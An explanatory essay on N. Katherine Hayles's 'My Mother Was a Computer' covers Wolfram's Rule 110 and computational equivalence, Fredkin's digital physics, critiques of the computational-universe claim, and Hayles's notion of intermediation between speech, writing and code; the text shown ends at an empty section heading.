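# N. Katherine Hayles's "My Mother Was a Computer" and the claim that the universe computes

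## The book and the science it discusses

N. Katherine Hayles's *My Mother Was a Computer* (2005) studies how computer code interacts with speech, print and literature. Hayles, an American literary scholar, held a chair in literature at the University of California, Los Angeles, when the book came out. Much of the book concerns a proposal by several scientists, among them Stephen Wolfram and Edward Fredkin, that computational processes running beneath all physical reality generate the universe. Hayles calls this claim the Computational Universe. She uses "Regime of Computation" for the wider worldview, with its practices and institutions, in which computation explains matter, life, mind and culture.

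The book is the last of a trilogy. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), Hayles argued against the expectation, which she associates with the roboticist Hans Moravec, that people will one day upload their minds into computers and leave their bodies behind. In *Writing Machines* (2002), she turned to the physical form of literary works and to what she calls materiality, the property that emerges when a text's physical features interact with its ways of making meaning. By 2005 she thought a simple opposition between disembodied information and embodied people had become too crude. She points to the mobile devices, satellite networks and internet traffic that had spread through developed countries in the half decade after the first book. The third book therefore examines computation and how it affects texts and their readers.

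### The title

Hayles borrowed her title from Anne Balsamo's *Technologies of the Gendered Body* (1995), where the sentence opens a chapter. Balsamo's mother had worked as a computer, which in the 1930s and 1940s meant a person, usually a woman, who did calculations for a living. Hayles dedicated her own book "To my mother, who was not a computer".

For Hayles the sentence has several other meanings. It marks the shift of calculation from people to machines, which is why a remark about someone's job now sounds like a confused claim about parentage. It also alludes to Mother Nature. People in earlier centuries saw her as the source of physical reality and human behaviour, but in the Computational Universe a Universal Computer takes her place and becomes "the Motherboard of us all". A third meaning comes from artificial life, whose researchers breed populations of simulated organisms. They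 often say that a program "gives birth" to its creatures, and such a creature might say "my mother was a computer" if asked about its parents. Hayles is wary of this way of talking because it attributes human motives to software and encourages people to think of themselves as programs.

The title also alludes to the media theorist Friedrich Kittler, who argued that nineteenth-century mothers taught their children to read by sounding out words, and that the children went on hearing the mother's voice when they read novels silently. Hayles suggests that the computer's beeps, clicks and tones have partly replaced that voice.

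### Computation in any material

In her first chapter, Hayles uses "computation" to mean a process that digital computers and many other things can carry out. It starts from a few elements and a few logical operations, and needs at minimum a distinction between one and zero. Repeated often enough, the operations build structures complex enough to simulate turbulent water, a society or a chain of reasoning. Almost any material can be used for computation, and Hayles mentions solutions of DNA, a computer that Daniel Hillis made from Tinkertoys as a child, and the giant iron beams that John von Neumann imagined a factory arranging into binary code.

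Her formal model is the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of squares, each holding a symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, a finite table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or an instruction to halt. Turing showed that one such machine, the universal Turing machine, can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of that machine. Its table stays the same whichever machine it imitates, and only the starting contents of the tape change. A system that can imitate any Turing machine in this way is called universal.

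A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change in discrete steps, each following a fixed rule that depends only on nearby cells. In Hayles's example, all the cells of a square grid update at once, and each cell turns on if at least two of its four neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. Von Neumann experimented with such grids, and John Conway's Game of Life made them famous because its patterns seem alive. The German engineer Konrad Zuse suggested that cellular automata might be the basis of the physical universe.

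### Rule 110

The automaton that matters most to Wolfram's case is simpler than Hayles's square grid. It has a single row of cells, each white (0) or black (1), and a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, and there are 256 possible lists. This is Rule 110:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
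|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outcomes, read as the binary number 01101110, equal 110, which gives the rule its name. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, states the rule in one sentence: a 0 becomes a 1 if the cell on its right is 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1. All other cells stay the same. Wolfram also writes the rule as arithmetic. If p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells, the new value is the remainder when (1 + p)qr + q + r is divided by 2.

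Take one black cell in an endless white row. The white cell to its left has the neighbourhood 001 and becomes 1. The black cell has the neighbourhood 010 and stays 1, and the white cell to its right has 100 and stays 0. The row is now 11. At the next step the neighbourhoods 001, 011 and 110 all give 1, which makes 111. Then the middle cell has black on both sides and goes white, so the next row is 1101. The first six rows are:

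```
     1
    11
   111
  1101
 11111
110001
```

The pattern grows only to the left, because 001 gives 1 while 100 gives 0. With other starting rows, small structures called gliders travel across a regular background and change one another when they collide.

Wolfram suspected by 1985 that these structures could be made to compute. In a note on Wolfram Science, the website of his book, he recounts that he decided in 1991 to settle the question and gave the details to a young assistant, Matthew Cook. Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal and published the proof in 2004 in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, in the journal *Complex Systems*. Hayles credits Wolfram with the discovery in her book (page 19), although she named Cook in a talk in October 2004, according to Wardrip-Fruin's notes from the talk, *N. Katherine Hayles — Living in Computational Spaces* (2004).

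Universality here means that Rule 110 can carry out the computation of any Turing machine, given a starting row that encodes the machine and its tape. The encoding goes through two intermediate systems. In a tag system, each step removes a fixed number of symbols from the front of a string and adds new ones at the end, chosen according to the first symbol removed. A cyclic tag system works on a string of Ys and Ns. It cycles through a list of strings in a fixed order and adds the current one to the end whenever the symbol at the front is a Y. Cook turns the Ys and Ns into clusters of gliders. The starting row has a central pattern with a repeating pattern on either side, and as the rule runs, the sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the original machine halts. Researchers at first thought that simulating a Turing machine this way would take exponentially more time, but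 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that polynomial time is enough.

So Rule 110 can compute whatever a laptop can, given enough cells and steps. The program has to be in the starting row, though, and a lone black cell contains no program. People were surprised that a rule with only eight cases was enough. In the early 1970s the simplest known universal automata of this nearest-neighbour type used 18 colours. By the late 1980s, Wolfram reports, the number was down to seven, which still meant a rule with 343 cases.

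### Computational equivalence

If a rule that fits into one sentence is universal, universality is probably common, in nature as well as in mathematics. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram went on from this to a much broader thesis, the Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to this principle, almost any behaviour that is not obviously simple corresponds to a computation of equal sophistication. Wolfram holds that there is essentially one highest level of sophistication and that almost every process that does not look simple has reached it, so brains and supercomputers do not rank above most other processes that look complex.

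The principle goes beyond what Cook proved. Wolfram acknowledges that a rule's universality guarantees only that some starting condition will make it perform a sophisticated computation. Under the principle, ordinary, simple starting conditions will nearly always do so too, provided that the resulting behaviour does not look simple. Wolfram describes the principle as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition.

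On page 19 Hayles finds three claims in the principle. One is that a computation can in principle simulate any complex behaviour, including human thought and action. This follows from there being a single highest level, since a universal system can perform whatever computation the behaviour corresponds to.

A process is computationally irreducible if no method much shorter than running it will give its outcome. Parts of Rule 110's behaviour are clearly reducible. If the pattern starts from one black cell, we know without drawing the rows that after n steps it is n + 1 cells long and has a 1 at each end. No such formula is known for the rule's behaviour in general. Turing's work implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary machine will halt, so in Cook's construction no general method can tell from the starting row whether the sequence that signals halting will ever appear.

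Wolfram derives irreducibility from the principle. To predict a system faster than it runs, the predictor has to perform a more sophisticated computation than the system does. If both are at the highest level, it cannot, and must follow the system step by step. Chaotic systems are hard to predict for a different reason, because nobody knows their starting state exactly. Wolfram explains that an irreducible system takes the full amount of work even for someone who knows the rules and the starting state perfectly. Hayles sees a shift in where the intellectual labour falls. The equations of classical physics may be hard to solve, but one solution then covers a great many cases, whereas an automaton's rules are trivial and all the work is in running them.

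The last claim is that computation generates complex behaviour, in organisms and societies as much as in physics. Hayles says that this claim often goes unstated, and she disputes inferring it from simulation. Wolfram words it most clearly for physics, in the section *Ultimate Models for the Universe*, where he asks whether some simple program, run for long enough, would reproduce the universe "in every detail". He writes that such a program would represent exactly how the universe operates, rather than approximate it.

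### Fredkin's digital physics

Edward Fredkin reached a similar view from the properties of particles. Electrons, protons and neutrons have charges of −1, +1 and 0 respectively. Every atomic nucleus contains a whole number of protons and neutrons, and spin comes in whole or half units. Hayles reports on page 23 that Fredkin takes these facts as signs that the universe is digital at its most basic level. In his view, which he calls digital philosophy, space, time and state are discrete, and physics is a digital process.

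In his 1992 paper *Finite Nature*, Fredkin presents the step from particles to space and time as an extrapolation from the history of science. Physicists once wondered whether matter, electricity, light and angular momentum were smooth or grainy, and all four turned out to be grainy. The question is still open for space and time, but Fredkin assumes that they are grainy too. Every finite volume of space-time would then have a finite number of possible states. If the next state of each small region depends only on the regions around it, physics is a cellular automaton.

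Fredkin supposes that the cells measure between 10⁻¹³ centimetres and the Planck length of about 1.6 × 10⁻³³ centimetres. Near the lower limit, an electron would occupy a volume that holds more than 10⁶⁰ bits. The automaton must also be universal, because people have built universal computers inside the physical world. Since any universal computer can simulate any other, Fredkin draws the odd conclusion that nothing in physics depends on what kind of machine runs it. He calls that machine the Engine and puts it outside the universe, just as a computer that simulates the air in a wind tunnel is not in the wind tunnel.

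Quantum mechanics is the obvious difficulty, because it gives probabilities, while an automaton follows its rule without chance. Fredkin answers that quantum events only look random, because information enters every region from all directions and an observer inside the system can never keep track of it. He calls this condition "unknowable determinism". He also hoped to derive quantum mechanics from the behaviour of the cells, in a theory he named digital mechanics, but he accepts that this is impossible if nature is continuous. In 2005 Hayles wrote that Fredkin's team had made some progress but had not yet reached the goal.

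Fredkin and Wolfram largely agree about prediction. Astronomers can compute the motion of the planets faster than the planets move, but Fredkin regards this as a special case and thinks that most microscopic events cannot be computed faster than they happen. He also proposes a conservation law under which no information is ever lost if the automaton is reversible, meaning that a second rule can run every history backwards.

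### Emergence in levels

Wolfram and Fredkin both start at the lowest level, with cells and a rule. Hayles turns to the biophysicist Harold Morowitz for an account of the levels above. His subject is emergence, in which a whole system has properties that none of its parts has alone. For example, a glider in Rule 110 moves across the row, but each cell stays in place and only switches between black and white. Emergent properties come from interactions between the parts, and the feedback is usually too complex to solve on paper, so researchers have to run a simulation.

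Morowitz adds that emergence can build on itself. Hayles uses the term dynamical hierarchy for a series of levels in which the patterns that emerge at one level become the building blocks of the next. In *The Emergence of Everything* (2002), Morowitz tells the history of the cosmos as 28 such emergences. The website Integral World lists the first six as the primordium (the Big Bang and the minutes after it), large-scale structure, stars, the elements, solar systems and planets. Exploding stars supply the heavy elements, and life needs a planet to begin on. Later stages include animals, primates, tools, language and philosophy. Morowitz sorts the stages into four groups: the emergence of the cosmos, of life, of mind, and of mind contemplating mind.

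No computer could simulate this whole history. Hayles explains the term "transcomputable" (page 26), which describes a problem so large that all the computing power on Earth would make little progress on it. Researchers approach such problems with selection rules that eliminate all but the most likely possibilities. The result explains how things came to be as they are, but it seldom predicts anything. Morowitz still expects most future progress to come from simulation, and he compares the digital computer's importance for complex systems to that of calculus for physics. He considers humans the most complex systems to have emerged so far, and he places them at the threshold of the fourth group because they have begun to recreate inside computers the kind of process that produced them.

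## The Regime of Computation as mechanism and as metaphor

The Computational Universe is a claim about physics that physicists may one day confirm or refute, while the Regime of Computation is a worldview that can spread through laboratories, armies and novels whether or not that claim is true. Hayles calls computation a "means" when it is the mechanism that produces reality, and a "metaphor" when it is an image through which a culture understands nature and itself. She is mainly interested in how the two affect each other. In her acknowledgments, she admits that she began the project, and to some extent finished it, "intensely ambivalent" about the Regime.

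### From model to mechanism

Hayles thinks that Wolfram slides between treating computation as a mechanism and treating it as a metaphor. On page 20, she compares two passages of *A New Kind of Science*. On page 366 of that book, Wolfram answers people who object that real systems plainly do not consist of cells following a rule. She reports that he sees no reason why a model should "actually operate like the system itself". On page 434, he says he uses simple programs "as metaphors for physical systems", and then asks whether physical systems might at some level really run on such a program.

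Hayles's quotation from page 366 leaves out the start of Wolfram's sentence, which begins "below the level of these effects" on Wolfram Science. His example is a snowflake, where new ice inhibits further growth around it. An automaton can reproduce this effect with a rule about cells, and the rule need not match the movements of water molecules. Similarly, Wolfram says, differential equations describe a planet's motion, but nobody imagines a device inside the planet that solves them. The passage on page 434 comes from his discussion of fundamental physics, where he asks about the lowest level. A model of that level would have no finer detail to leave out, so the two passages don't contradict each other.

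The slide is easier to see when Wolfram writes about society. *When Modeling Social Systems, Models ≠ the Modeled* quotes his claim that simple programs offer a better chance of "capturing fundamental mechanisms for phenomena in the social sciences". A society is far above the lowest level of physics, so his defence of the snowflake model doesn't justify calling these programs mechanisms.

Hayles asks what it is like to live in a culture where it is an open question whether the universe computes. She does not try to settle the question, which she calls "undecidable" at present. She means that nobody has settled it, whereas in Turing's work the word means that no method could.

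### How the metaphor acts on the world

Hayles finds three ways in which means and metaphor become entangled (pages 20–22). The simplest is that metaphors change how people see themselves. She takes her evidence from Sherry Turkle's studies of computer users, among them a shy young man who told Turkle, "Reality is not my best window."

Imagined futures can also reshape institutions, and Hayles's example is "network-centric warfare". Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka argued that the US military should organize itself around information networks instead of tanks, ships and aircraft. Units would coordinate from the bottom up, in "swarms", instead of waiting for orders from a chain of command. By acting fast enough, they could achieve "lock-out", which means disrupting an opponent's ability to plan. The standard example of lock-out comes from business, where a slight lead in the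 video recorder market let VHS shut out Betamax, which was in some ways the better system.

Hayles concludes that even if code is not "originally ontological" (part of what the world basically consists of), it becomes so through such feedback. This conclusion goes too far, because an army that reorganizes around networks changes its own structure and perhaps the outcome of wars, but not what matter is. The strategists' argument, as she reports it, also rests on speed and flexibility, which would be just as useful in a universe with no digital basis. The case shows the Regime's power over institutions but has no bearing on whether the universe computes.

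The third entanglement is the unsettled status of the hypothesis. It has been neither widely accepted nor definitively refuted, so scientists can treat it as a research programme and novelists can use it as a premise.

Some critics doubt that means and metaphor can be separated. In *Mediating Intermediation*, his review of the book, Neil Easterbrook complains that Hayles "neglects to interrogate metaphor". He points to her summary of Fredkin, in which the universe is digital all the way down and is software running on a universal computer. He observes that almost every part of that phrase is figurative, and he is tempted to write "metaphors all the way down" in the margin. He is right about "software" and "running", which carry over assumptions from office machines, such as separate hardware underneath. But Fredkin's claim that space, time and state are discrete can be stated without those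 words, and it is either true or false.

### Clockwork and symptom

Before anyone compared the universe to a computer, eighteenth-century commentators, impressed by Newton's laws and better clocks, declared it a clockwork. Hayles (page 3) draws on the literary scholar Marjorie Hope Nicolson to argue that this image conveyed order and predictability very well. It also hid things that later found expression in Romantic poetry, quantum mechanics and complexity theory. Hayles expects the computer likewise to give real insight into some aspects of reality and hide others, including much of what the humanities say about subjectivity.

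In her last chapter, Hayles tries out a harsher reading that treats Wolfram's belief as a symptom. She draws on the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who illustrates a "teleological illusion" with a joke: my father was born in Manchester, my mother in Bristol and I in London, so how strange that the three of us should have met! The speaker reasons back from his own existence and treats the accidents that led to it as if they had been meant to produce him. On this reading, Wolfram produces complex patterns on a computer, then reasons backwards to the conclusion that automata produced everything, including the computer and his own brain. Wikipedia's article on Wolfram's book quotes a similar point from the physicist Steven Weinberg, that a carpenter looking at the moon might suppose it is made of wood.

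Hayles adds that Wolfram takes objections as proof that he is right. In February 2003 he lectured at the California Institute of Technology, and the moderator, Steven Koonin, asked a panel of scientists whether the "new kind of science" would count as a paradigm shift in twenty years. They all said no. Wolfram replied that people always react to a paradigm shift this way, and Koonin answered that they would react the same way if it were not one.

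All of this may be true of Wolfram without counting against his physics, because tracing a belief to its culture does not show that it is false. Clocks may have made the clockwork universe attractive, but Newton's laws still predicted the planets' motions. The clockwork picture failed later because atoms did not behave as it required. The symptom reading can explain why the idea that the universe computes appealed to people before there was much evidence for it, which is a good reason to ask for more evidence.

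### Egan's dust

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) is a good test of the symptom reading. Paul Durham wakes up believing that he is a Copy, a simulation of a human mind. In a series of experiments, the computer calculates his consciousness at longer and longer intervals, from a thousandth of a second to ten seconds, and he notices no gaps. He concludes that any mind assembles itself from states scattered at random through the universe, which he calls "dust", and that it needs no computer. He then turns out to be the flesh-and-blood Durham, the victim of a hoax he had helped to plan. Doctors declare him insane and operate on his brain, but he keeps his theory. He sells rich clients places in a simulated city that is supposed to keep running after its computers stop.

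In Egan's novel, Durham's theory is right and the city runs, even though the theory looks like a textbook symptom, since it grows out of his own peculiar situation and promises him immortality. A psychiatrist who judged the theory by Durham's history would have got the physics of that world wrong. Hayles sees that Egan inverts Žižek, because the illusion is now the ordinary, sane belief that the self is continuous. A novel cannot establish whether our own universe computes, but this one shows that diagnosing the person who holds a theory does not settle whether its physics is correct.

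Hayles also finds an apparent fallacy in the experiments (page 224). Each step of a simulation uses the results of the step before, so in general nobody can run one backwards or in random order and count on the same outcome. Reversible automata are an exception. Egan conceded in an interview that in the time-reversed experiments the Copy's experience might first arise when someone works out the final state to load it, but he did not think this changed anything. Durham's reasoning has a larger gap. His experiments lengthen the time between steps, but each step still produces the next. In the dust no state produces any other, so the experiments do not support the theory he draws from them.

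### Hayles's objections

On pages 24 to 29, Hayles turns from the culture to the science and argues that Wolfram, Fredkin and Morowitz all claim much more than they demonstrate. She mainly objects that Wolfram shows only one level of emergence. The cells in his automata form complex patterns, but those patterns never become the parts of something more complex. She credits this point to the inventor Ray Kurzweil and adds that automata do not organize themselves into bacteria or viruses, let alone animals. Morowitz does describe many levels, but he mostly explains what each level needs rather than how it produces the next.

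Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation, so some starting row would make it run a simulation with as many levels as one likes. This only partly answers Hayles, because a programmer would have to build those levels into the row, and she is asking for levels that form by themselves. Her objection therefore counts against the Principle of Computational Equivalence, according to which simple starting conditions are usually enough. Wolfram could answer that a pattern may be as sophisticated as a brain without being organized like one, but then the principle explains very little about brains.

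Hayles was optimistic that others would fill the gap. On page 28 she thinks it likely that simulations will achieve hierarchies of several levels "within the next three or four years", which means by about 2009. She gives no test of what counts as a new level, so it is hard to say whether the forecast came true. This difficulty had already come up in her October 2004 talk, where, according to Wardrip-Fruin's notes, she mentioned that Luc Steels claimed to have gone beyond one level and that people were not yet convinced. Her colleague Nicholas Gessler suggested that a second mechanism could represent the patterns from the first level and use them as its building blocks. Critics could then ask whether the new level had emerged or the programmer had put it there.

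Kurzweil also accused Wolfram of playing down evolution, as did the artificial-life researcher Christopher Adami on the Caltech panel. Wolfram's own words support the accusation. The blog post *Wolfram's "Science"* quotes him as suspecting that many of the most striking visual differences between organisms, such as pigmentation patterns, have "almost nothing to do with natural selection". He may be right about some shells but wrong about eyes and wings, where selection explains a great deal. But this is a dispute within biology. Natural selection can run on a computer, as it does in Karl Sims's simulated creatures, which Hayles discusses in another chapter, so it is compatible with a computational universe.

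Hayles adds that Wolfram and Fredkin both undervalue analog processes, which vary continuously. A DNA sequence is digital, but a protein has to fold, through continuous changes of shape, before the gene's information does anything. Similarly, a music CD stores numbers, but a microphone first has to capture the sound wave. These examples are valid, but they don't show whether nature is continuous at the lowest level. A protein is enormous compared with Fredkin's cells, so its folding could look continuous even if the underlying process is discrete.

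Hayles also weakens the objection herself. On page 25 she allows that analog processes can count as analog computation. If so, the objection applies only to the claim that the universe is digital, not to the claim that it computes. But if a continuous process counts as computing simply because it follows a law, then "the universe computes" means hardly more than "the universe follows laws".

Finally, she objects that Wolfram often fails to connect his automata to actual physical mechanisms. One reply is that simple models offer a different kind of explanation from detailed ones and can be compelling because they are simple, as Runestone Academy's textbook chapter *What is this a Model of?* explains. That is a fair defence of the snowflake model, but not of the claim that the program is the mechanism. For fundamental physics, Wolfram answers that a very simple ultimate model would have no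 room for recognizable parts of known physics, so particles and forces would have to emerge from it. The test of such a model is then whether they do emerge. Hayles considers Fredkin's programme more ambitious in this respect, because he set out to derive particle physics from his cells.

### Bell's theorem and the Wolfram Physics Project

One version of the Computational Universe faced a serious objection before Hayles's book came out. In his 2002 model of fundamental physics, Wolfram gave up the fixed grid and represented space as a network of points, with a rule that keeps replacing small pieces of the network with others. He wanted the model to be deterministic and to have "causal invariance", which means that the order of the replacements doesn't affect which events depend on which. Scott Aaronson's *Book Review* (2002) of *A New Kind of Science* argues that no such model can both reproduce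 quantum mechanics and respect special relativity.

The argument uses a game in which Alice and Bob, who cannot communicate, each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. They win if their answers differ when both inputs are 1 and agree in the other three cases. Without quantum mechanics they can win at most three times in four, for example by always answering 0. If they share a pair of entangled particles, they can use Aaronson's protocol to win about 80.2 per cent of the time. Wolfram tried to explain such correlations with "long-range threads", direct connections that form in the network when particles collide and remain when the particles move apart.

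Aaronson showed that the threads do not help Alice and Bob win more often. By relativity, there must be one order of events in which Alice answers before anything happens at Bob's end, and another in which Bob answers first. In each order, the first player's answer cannot depend on the second player's input. Causal invariance requires both orders to give the same answers, so neither answer can depend on the other player's input, and the two can again win at most three times in four.

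Todd Rowland, who worked for Wolfram, replied that a single replacement might cover both measurements at once, so that neither came first. Aaronson answered that observers moving at some speeds would then see this one event happen at two different times. Those who saw it once would have a privileged point of view, which relativity forbids. He concluded that probability has to enter at the fundamental level, not just through observers' ignorance. Fredkin's automaton has no threads, and it faces the same limit unless it also correlates the supposedly random inputs with the particles. Hayles knew of Aaronson's review and cites it in an endnote (page 261) as an example of how other theories force changes in Wolfram's. The endnote fits poorly with her view that the question is undecidable. The general idea was still open in 2005, but there was already a strong argument against Wolfram's version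 of it.

Wolfram later changed the model, and in 2020 he launched the Wolfram Physics Project to search for a fundamental rule. *Some Relativistic and Gravitational Properties of the Wolfram Model* (2020) replaces the network with a hypergraph, in which one connection can join more than two points. The new model is also no longer deterministic in the old sense. It is a "multiway" system, which *Quantum Gates from Wolfram Model Multiway Rewriting Systems* (2025) defines as one that applies every possible rule in every possible order and keeps all the resulting histories. Wolfram had excluded such systems in 2002. Aaronson's proof assumed that each replacement acts on one definite network, so it does not directly rule out the new model. But according to *Axiomatic Quantum Field Theory in Discrete Spacetime via Multiway Causal Structure* (2023), the model's full account of general relativity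 still depends on causal invariance, so its supporters still have to get quantum correlations out of the many histories without losing that property.

The blog post *Why Stephen Wolfram's research program is a dead end* (2020) dismisses the project as largely a waste of time, while the writer Rudy Rucker calls himself a disciple. In *the wolfram physics project*, Rucker (2020) recalls asking Wolfram years earlier what engineers thought of his automaton models of turbulence. "Some say it's wrong, and some say it's trivial," Wolfram told him, and thought this was a good position to be in. A more specific worry is the framework's breadth, since *Ruliology* (2023) counts cellular automata, string rewriting and hypergraph rewriting all as Wolfram models. Until the search picks out a particular rule, it is hard to say what observation would count against the framework.

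### Entailment, proof and simulation

Some of the recent arguments depend on a distinction that Hayles missed, between what a rule entails and what can be worked out quickly. On page 23 she writes that the consequences of a simulation "are not logically entailed by the starting point", and she says this is why nobody can skip running it. For a deterministic rule this is a mistake. One black cell and the table for Rule 110 entail that the sixth row is 110001, just as axioms entail a theorem. Irreducibility means only that there is no much shorter way to find out. Hayles uses the supposed lack of entailment to contrast the Regime with systems that derive everything from first premises, such as Euclid's geometry. But a simulation is also a derivation from premises, only a very long one, and it can surprise the people watching even though its premises entail every result.

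A similar confusion affects a prominent argument against a computable universe. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a set of axioms with mechanical rules of proof. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of this kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They infer that no algorithm can capture all of physical reality, and therefore that the universe cannot be a simulation. They also cite undecidable questions within physics. For example, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary quantum system has a gap between its lowest energy and the next.

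Redden (2025) replied in *Provability vs. Execution* that a computer can follow rules without proving everything that is true about them. In Conway's Game of Life, no general method can determine whether a pattern will ever settle down, but a computer can always calculate the next step. Gödel's theorem would rule out a simulated universe only if getting from one moment to the next required answering an undecidable question, and nobody has shown that it does. Redden's reply convincingly removes an objection, but it gives no positive reason to think that the universe is computable.

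The main support for the claim that the universe computes is the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Deutsch showed that ordinary Turing machines cannot simulate quantum systems in his strict sense, so he introduced the universal quantum computer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) objects that the principle is only a conjecture, and that physics has good models only of artificial or highly idealized settings. The first objection is correct, but the second is weaker, because the lack of a model for a brain may reflect the limits of present science and not a limit on what anyone could compute.

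A proof of Deutsch's principle would show that computers can simulate everything physical, but it would not establish the Computational Universe. Hayles criticized Wolfram for moving from the claim that computation can simulate a process to the claim that computation generates it. The second claim is especially hard to test in Fredkin's version, where nothing in physics depends on what kind of machine is running it.

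## Intermediation between people and machines, language and code

People and computers change each other whether or not computation generates the universe, and Hayles calls this process "intermediation", a term her husband, Nicholas Gessler, suggested. On page 7 of her 2005 book, she uses it for complex transactions between bodies and texts and between different media. On pages 31–33, she extends it to interactions between language and code, analog and digital representation, and people and machines. Influence runs in both directions in all these cases, and she refuses to treat any one participant as the starting point.

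Hayles compares this to the evolution of predators and prey. In a single encounter they are opponents, but over many generations each side develops new strategies in response to the other's, so the speed of foxes and hares can only be explained by considering both animals together. Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or compete, the outcome can be very different when the same players meet repeatedly.

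The media scholars Jay Bolter and Richard Grusin already had a similar term, "remediation", for the way new media refashion older ones. They describe two opposed strategies: "immediacy", in which a medium seems transparent and viewers forget it is there, and "hypermediacy", in which it draws attention to itself. Hayles does not adopt their word because it places the start of the cycle of refashioning in one particular medium and because readers already associate it with these two strategies. The first reason is a little unfair, since she also credits Bolter and Grusin with tracing feedback between old and new media. Intermediation is mainly broader than remediation, covering code and the people who use it as well as media.

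### Kittler and Hansen

Hayles places her idea between two rival accounts of media. Friedrich Kittler wrote that "media determine our situation" and regarded people's bodies and selves as products of the media they use. He also thought the computer was absorbing every other medium, because sound, images and text can all be converted into numbers. Hayles replies that books have changed but remain a distinct medium. Most are now printed from digital files, and many have become more visual, but readers enjoy the particular qualities of print more now that they can compare it with other media.

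Mark Hansen, another media theorist, argues in *New Philosophy for New Media* that digital information has no form until an embodied person frames it, for example as an image. Kittler relied on Claude Shannon's theory of information, which separates information from meaning. Hansen instead revives Donald MacKay's alternative, which centres on the receiver. Hayles finds this somewhat disingenuous because Shannon's theory prevailed for a good reason. Nobody could reliably measure information as MacKay defined it, and that was still true in 2005.

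Hayles holds that people invent media and give them a purpose, and that media in turn train people's perceptions and responses. She kept to this view in a later chapter, where she finds that Kittler and Hansen each give only a partial account. She pictures the two men on a seesaw, each overlooking the beam that connects him to the other. *ENG_6801 Draft for Module 3* (2008), a blog post on her book *Electronic Literature* (2008), describes the example she used there against Kittler. Currency traders watch global markets in real time on screens that give them an unusual sense of time. But the aggression of the trading floor also shapes their world, and the screens alone cannot account for it.

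Kittler could accept all of this and still maintain that media influence people much more than people influence media. The claim that influence runs both ways is weak until someone shows, for a particular case, how each side affects the other and by how much. Hayles's most detailed attempt to show this is her comparison of speech, writing and code.

### Speech, writing and code

Hayles relies on the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure for her account of speech. He divided a sign into a signifier (a pattern of sound) and a signified (the concept that goes with it), and held that no natural connection links the two. For her account of writing, she relies on the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who argued that because readers can take a written phrase out of its context and quote it in any other, its meaning is never finally fixed.

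She then proposes that the signifiers in a computer are voltages, and that the signified is the interpretation the next layer of code gives to a voltage. In the chips she describes on page 43, zero volts stands for the digit 0 and five volts for the digit 1. If a fluctuation produces half a volt, the circuit can easily correct it to zero, because half a volt is much closer to zero than to five. The resulting digits act as signifiers for a higher layer, and so on up to the languages programmers write in.

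Every instruction has to end up as voltages, but the top layers look very different from the bottom one. Hayles borrows an example from Bruce Eckel's textbook *Thinking in C++*. A programmer using an older language has to think in terms of the machine, as in "set the bit in the chip that means that the relay will close". In C++ the same programmer can describe the task, "put the grommet in the bin", and leave more of the translation to the language.

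No two people pronounce a word identically, and Saussure also had to set such small variations aside, which he did by defining the signifier as an idealized sound pattern. Hayles points out that he did this in theory, after the fact, whereas a circuit physically corrects a stray voltage while the program runs. This is one of her main reasons for thinking that code depends more closely on its material than speech does in Saussure's account.

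It also explains why code leaves so little room for the shifting meanings that interested Derrida. At the lowest level, every change of voltage must have one exact interpretation, or the program will probably fail. Higher up, programs can tolerate more ambiguity. A spell checker offers the closest matches for a string of letters that is not in its dictionary. A hypertext story can hold many paths that readers combine in different ways, but only because the computer stores every passage at a definite address. In both examples the ambiguity comes from people. The spell checker follows exact instructions to draw up its list, but the word the writer had in mind is uncertain.

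Code also acts when it runs. Philosophers call an utterance performative if saying it does something, as when an official says "I pronounce you husband and wife". Hayles argues that code is performative in a much stronger sense (page 50). The official's words take effect because people accept them, while a running program changes what a machine does regardless of what anyone thinks. She quotes the media theorist Alexander Galloway, who calls code "the only language that is executable", and the software engineer Ellen Ullman, who says that a program's only meaning is what it does.

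One objection is that the text a programmer writes is usually not what the machine executes. A compiler or interpreter translates it into binary instructions, and the same text may behave differently on another system or not run at all. If it contains a mistake, it will also do something the programmer never intended. Hayles's own account contains most of an answer. She says that code needs a platform to run on, that the machine ultimately determines whether code is intelligible, and that speech and writing have no equivalent of compiling. Her claim therefore holds for a program together with the machine that runs it, but not for the text alone. This makes code more like the wedding, where the official's words also do nothing without the right institution behind them. Code still differs in that nobody has to understand or accept a program for it to take effect.

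The screen is a poor guide to what the code is doing. Hayles cites the media theorist Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, who calls software ideology. Images of folders and trash cans give users an imaginary relationship to the machine, while commands they never see determine what they can do. Hayles concludes that cultural critics cannot leave code to programmers and engineers.

People also have to turn ordinary language into code, and they lose something when they do. Ullman built a system to help deliver information to AIDS patients. The staff who would use it asked how they would know whether clients had tuberculosis. They were afraid of sitting in a small, badly ventilated room with someone who had drug-resistant tuberculosis. Ullman put this on her list as some data elements to add to the screens and the database.

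Hayles has less evidence that code influences natural language than the reverse. She says that C++, which its designers modelled on natural language, has affected how people understand natural language. To support this, she quotes Eckel's view that computers are becoming an expressive medium like writing or painting, but that view is about computers, not English. A better example is "codework", in which writers such as Talan Memmott mix code and English into what Hayles calls a creole. Codework shows code changing how people write, but only among a small group of experimental artists.

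### The mollusc shell

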